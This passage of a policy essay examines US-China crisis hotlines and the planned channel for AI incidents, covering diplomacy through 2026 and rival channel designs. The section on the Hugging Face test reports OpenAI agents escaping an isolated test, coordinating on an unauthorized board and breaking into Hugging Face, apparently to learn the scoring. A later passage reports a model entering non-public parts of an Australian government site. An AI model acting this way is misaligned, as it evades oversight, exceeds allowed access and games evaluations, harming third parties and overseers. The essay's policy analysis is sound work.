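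Chinese strategists, as Freeman and McFarland report, argue instead that a hotline works like a seat belt for someone who intends to speed. They expect American pilots to fly closer to the Chinese coast if the pilots know Washington can always phone to explain a near miss, and China's real objection is to the flights themselves. They also think that agreeing on rules for such encounters would make the flights look legitimate. Miller called hotlines an insurance policy, and the Chinese objection is the familiar one that insured people take more risks. Beijing would rather discuss what it considers the root cause, Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and core interests.

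Some Chinese scholars add that the Soviet precedent doesn't apply to China. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Moscow and Washington were military equals, whereas China is the weaker party and can't safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassurance. Chinese military writers also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick, calming call would take away.

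The third explanation does not assume a strategy. Information in the Chinese system flows mainly downward, and an official who talks to foreigners without permission risks being accused of working under foreign influence. Officials therefore don't want to speak to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a position, which Freeman and McFarland say may take days or longer.

Each explanation fits some cases better than others. Slow decision-making could explain Beijing's late answer in 2001, but not its refusal in 2023, for which it gave a reason. If Beijing always saw a call as a license for American risk-taking, it would have had no reason to welcome Milley's in 2020. Freeman and McFarland think Chinese leaders welcomed that call because they believed an attack might be imminent and wanted to know American intentions, whereas the 2023 balloon incident did not frighten them. It also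 helped that participants in unofficial dialogues had passed China's fears to the Pentagon.

China is just as selective with its neighbors. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* notes that Beijing has repeatedly avoided its line with the Philippines, even when a call might have reduced the danger, but agreed to set one up with Vietnam's navy. It recommends that American planners treat Beijing's willingness to talk as an indicator of risk. By that logic, an unanswered call could be mildly good news, because it would suggest that Chinese leaders didn't expect a war.

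Silence is easy to misread, and invented numbers show by how much. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that a rival is preparing to attack, and that a rival preparing to attack would leave a message unanswered for half a day 95% of the time. If a peaceful rival almost always replied quickly, as Moscow usually did, and stayed silent only 10% of the time, silence would raise the estimate to

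0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.70.

If a peaceful rival needed a committee's approval to reply and stayed silent 85% of the time, the same silence would raise the probability that the rival was hostile only to about 0.22. An American president who learned about hotlines from the Cold War could therefore be badly frightened by a delay that is almost no evidence of hostility.

### Joint simulations with Chinese players

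Such misreadings have occurred in simulations with Chinese participants. None of the AI exercises described so far is known to have included any. *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and structured dialogues. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute and Iain Johnston of Harvard led the American side, and a Beijing foundation with links to the Chinese military led the Chinese side. The Chinese players were scholars, former officials and retired officers.

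According to the manual, several signaling problems appeared mainly in these simulations. Players were unsure which channels represented the other government. They missed signals or took them as catastrophic, and they forgot how long a government needs to agree on a position, so they read too much into silence from leaders. The manual advises officials to answer outreach promptly and not to assume that a failure to respond early in a crisis is hostile.

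It also reports that both sides often, though not always, looked for ways to de-escalate. But it doesn't count how often players used a channel or separate what happened in the games from the lessons of history. The Pentagon's intelligence agency and its Pacific command paid for the project. Retired Chinese officers may also speak more freely than serving ones. Still, these players knew from experience how their own government reaches decisions, which Americans playing the Chinese side could not.

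The games concerned political and military crises, most plausibly over Taiwan, and the manual treats AI as a complication. It warns that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and give them false confidence in a machine's assessment, which would make a two-day wait for an answer harder to tolerate.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The idea of an AI line between the two governments dates from 2023, when American and Chinese leaders met at Woodside, near San Francisco. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced of the need for an emergency channel for AI.

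The talks that followed, in Geneva in May 2024, disappointed the Americans. Four attendees recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but made no formal agreement.

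MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and withheld the model from general release. Elmgren and Koh see signs that Beijing was also taking the danger more seriously. Xi had begun to speak of "technological loss of control", and a 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

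President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, as CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump had told Fox News only that they had discussed guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists.

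The September talks were the first between the two governments devoted entirely to AI in Trump's second term, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Bessent, who led the American side, met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, wrote the next day that the talks had left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

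After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and what each called a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. They differ mainly in vocabulary, since the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses AI. A duty officer would need to know that the two terms mean the same thing here, because "superintelligence" usually has a narrower meaning.

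Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

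Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) presents the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements and mentions no progress on the incident channel.

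### What exists in December 2026

The two governments have agreed to create an incident channel, but nothing public shows that it is working. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks as a plan. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert. The next day, Al-Sayed (2026) still wrote of making the channel a reality in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

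Accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not fill any of these gaps or make clear whether officials held the separate dialogue session that both governments had promised for November. Neither government has reported using or testing the channel. The two leaders plan to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments also divide responsibility for AI differently. In Beijing, it belongs to the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, several agencies share it, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains. The 2024 Geneva meeting showed how easily talks fail when one side sends engineers and the other sends diplomats, and a night-time alert about a malfunctioning model would expose the same mismatch much faster.

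### Rival designs for the channel

The IAPS researchers have published two complementary proposals. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks modeled on the MMCA, where officials would agree on definitions, share information about risks, write procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterward. Subgroups would include cybersecurity specialists and people from the AI industry. The existing defense lines would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships.

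Elmgren and Koh propose a channel for urgent messages that would carry only technical facts about shared dangers, including malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental effects across borders. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse would not count. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side would use the channel to argue about who was to blame.

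The post suggests routing messages to technical experts without first sending them up the political chain, to save time. The State Department might lead on the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Routine exchanges would keep the staff in practice, much as launch notices do at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

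Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they think military channels are more exposed to political quarrels. The history supports this only in part. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing called off MMCA meetings, the model for the IAPS dialogue, but it also suspended climate talks, which civilians ran. Civilian hosts may protect a channel from a dispute over a ship or a plane, but probably not from one over Taiwan.

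A channel that bypasses the political chain may also be hard to build. If Chinese officials risk their careers by talking to Americans without approval, an expert at the Cyberspace Administration would wait for permission just as a colonel would. Freeman and McFarland like an idea from the risk analyst Christian Ruhl, a text-only line whose operators can acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior officer could acknowledge a warning without committing the leadership to anything, and Washington would at least know that it had arrived.

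MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest plan, in which technical experts from both governments would regularly compare methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. They add that the two sides might promise to contact each other between meetings when something extraordinary happens. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, went further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calling for an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and talks on slowing AI development.

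Most of the detailed designs are American. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, regrets that the lack of a clear public agenda has let the United States shape much of the discussion. The most specific Chinese proposal comes from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who took part in an unofficial dialogue that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have run since 2019. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents because one country's automatic cyber defense might look like an attack to the other and provoke a response before any human understood what had happened. A government could use it to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last option is useful because the sender could give a warning before anyone had agreed on the cause.

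Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control", because each might use the phrase to excuse a different amount of machine autonomy. The same worry applies to the agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen. In the Chinese version of Hoover's Taiwan game, the players' weapon fired without human control, although they insisted on it.

Chinese state television set out conditions in a post around the start of September, which many observers took as a signal before the talks. It called for the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and for the United States to show that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing sees the main danger in an American laboratory releasing a model too hastily. If so, the seat-belt objection could return in a new form, with Chinese officials suspecting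 that a channel for explaining accidents would let American companies keep having them.

### The Hugging Face test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, described the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

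No one was required to tell Beijing, and no channel existed for doing so. The table shows what each design would have required the United States to do if it had been in operation at the time.

| Design | Event that calls for a message | Would it have required one? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel announced in September | A "serious" incident involving a government's own models, with no public threshold | Impossible to tell |
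| Elmgren and Koh's incident channel | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No, because notices are voluntary |
| Godek and Elmgren's standing dialogue | Whatever the two sides agree in the notification procedures | Depends on those procedures, though officials could review the incident later |
| MacCarthy and Schonander's technical exchange | An extraordinary or urgent development | Only if the two sides had made the optional promise |
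| Jiang's military hotline | An unusual military or state AI operation | Probably not, since a private company ran the test |
| Center for American Progress's red phone | An urgent safety concern | It would fit, but the proposal states no duty |

None of them clearly requires a message. The best match is Elmgren and Koh's list of shared dangers, which includes loss of control. But even under their definition, American officials could reasonably have said that one company's break-in at another didn't endanger life or need a large-scale response. They would also have had a motive to say so, since sending a notice would reveal to a rival that an American laboratory had lost control of its own systems.

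Beijing had some interest in knowing about the incident, because Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face and agents that could get into it might have got into Chinese networks. But OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly that month, and after METR's investigation far more detail was public than a short official notice would have contained. A private message would have been most valuable before the disclosure, when an outsider who noticed the intrusion could not tell whose agents they were or whether anyone had sent them.

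Washington might not have been able to send a warning then. Al-Sayed points out that the government that sends a nuclear notice owns the missile, whereas a private company holds the facts about an AI incident. The United States regulates AI companies lightly, and the public learned of some of the recent hacking incidents only when companies reported them. OpenAI would have had to notice the break-in, understand it and tell officials before the State Department could warn Beijing. CAISI already works with the leading developers, but Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' domestic reporting systems remain underdeveloped. They would open the channel anyway and improve reporting while it runs. Al-Sayed argues that the channel would be pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

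A less famous case is a harder test because it crossed a border. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally, but if the website had been Chinese, the officials who found the intrusion would have seen an American system inside a government network and had good reason to suspect American intelligence. An early notice could have helped, but they would have had little reason to believe it without logs of the model's activity, which OpenAI would have held.

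A legal duty to send such notices would make a missing notice more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials find American AI agents in a network, have received no warning, and would normally put the chance that the intrusion is deliberate at 10%. If Washington reports only 30% of accidents under a voluntary scheme, the missing warning raises that estimate to about 14%. If Washington has promised to report every accident and usually reports 95%, the estimate rises to about 69%. The stricter rule would make an honest failure to report look like an attack, and such failures would be common as long as the government depends on companies to tell it what happened. A duty to report within a day of learning the facts would be safer than a duty to report at once, because Beijing would then know how long it might have to wait for notice of an accident.

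Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress urged the United States to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese delegates ask questions. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks honestly showing what Americans have observed is a powerful way to influence China. A warning about one's own product is more believable than one about a rival's because admitting the problem is embarrassing. Public accounts of the talks don't establish whether Bessent's team gave the briefing. Tsinghua CISS has since cited the incident as a reason sustained communication has become more vital.

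### Rehearsing the channel

Neither government has announced a joint exercise to rehearse the AI channel, and none of the designs above includes one. The regular non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh propose come closest. They would show that the line works and that someone reads it, as the test messages did on the Moscow hotline, but not what would happen when a message carried bad news.

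The nearest precedent is the set of unofficial simulations behind the Quincy manual, whose organizers already know how to get American and Chinese participants to play out a crisis together. An AI version could give each side's technical staff part of the evidence about a runaway model and ask them to write the notices that the real channel would carry. The organizers could then measure how long a message took to reach someone able to disconnect a server, and ask the recipients whether they had believed it. RAND's American players wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency but had no one with whom to test it.

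A rehearsal would also show whether the two governments understand a notice in the same way. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for reporting and responding, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A fictional incident meets that condition because neither side would have to admit to a real one.
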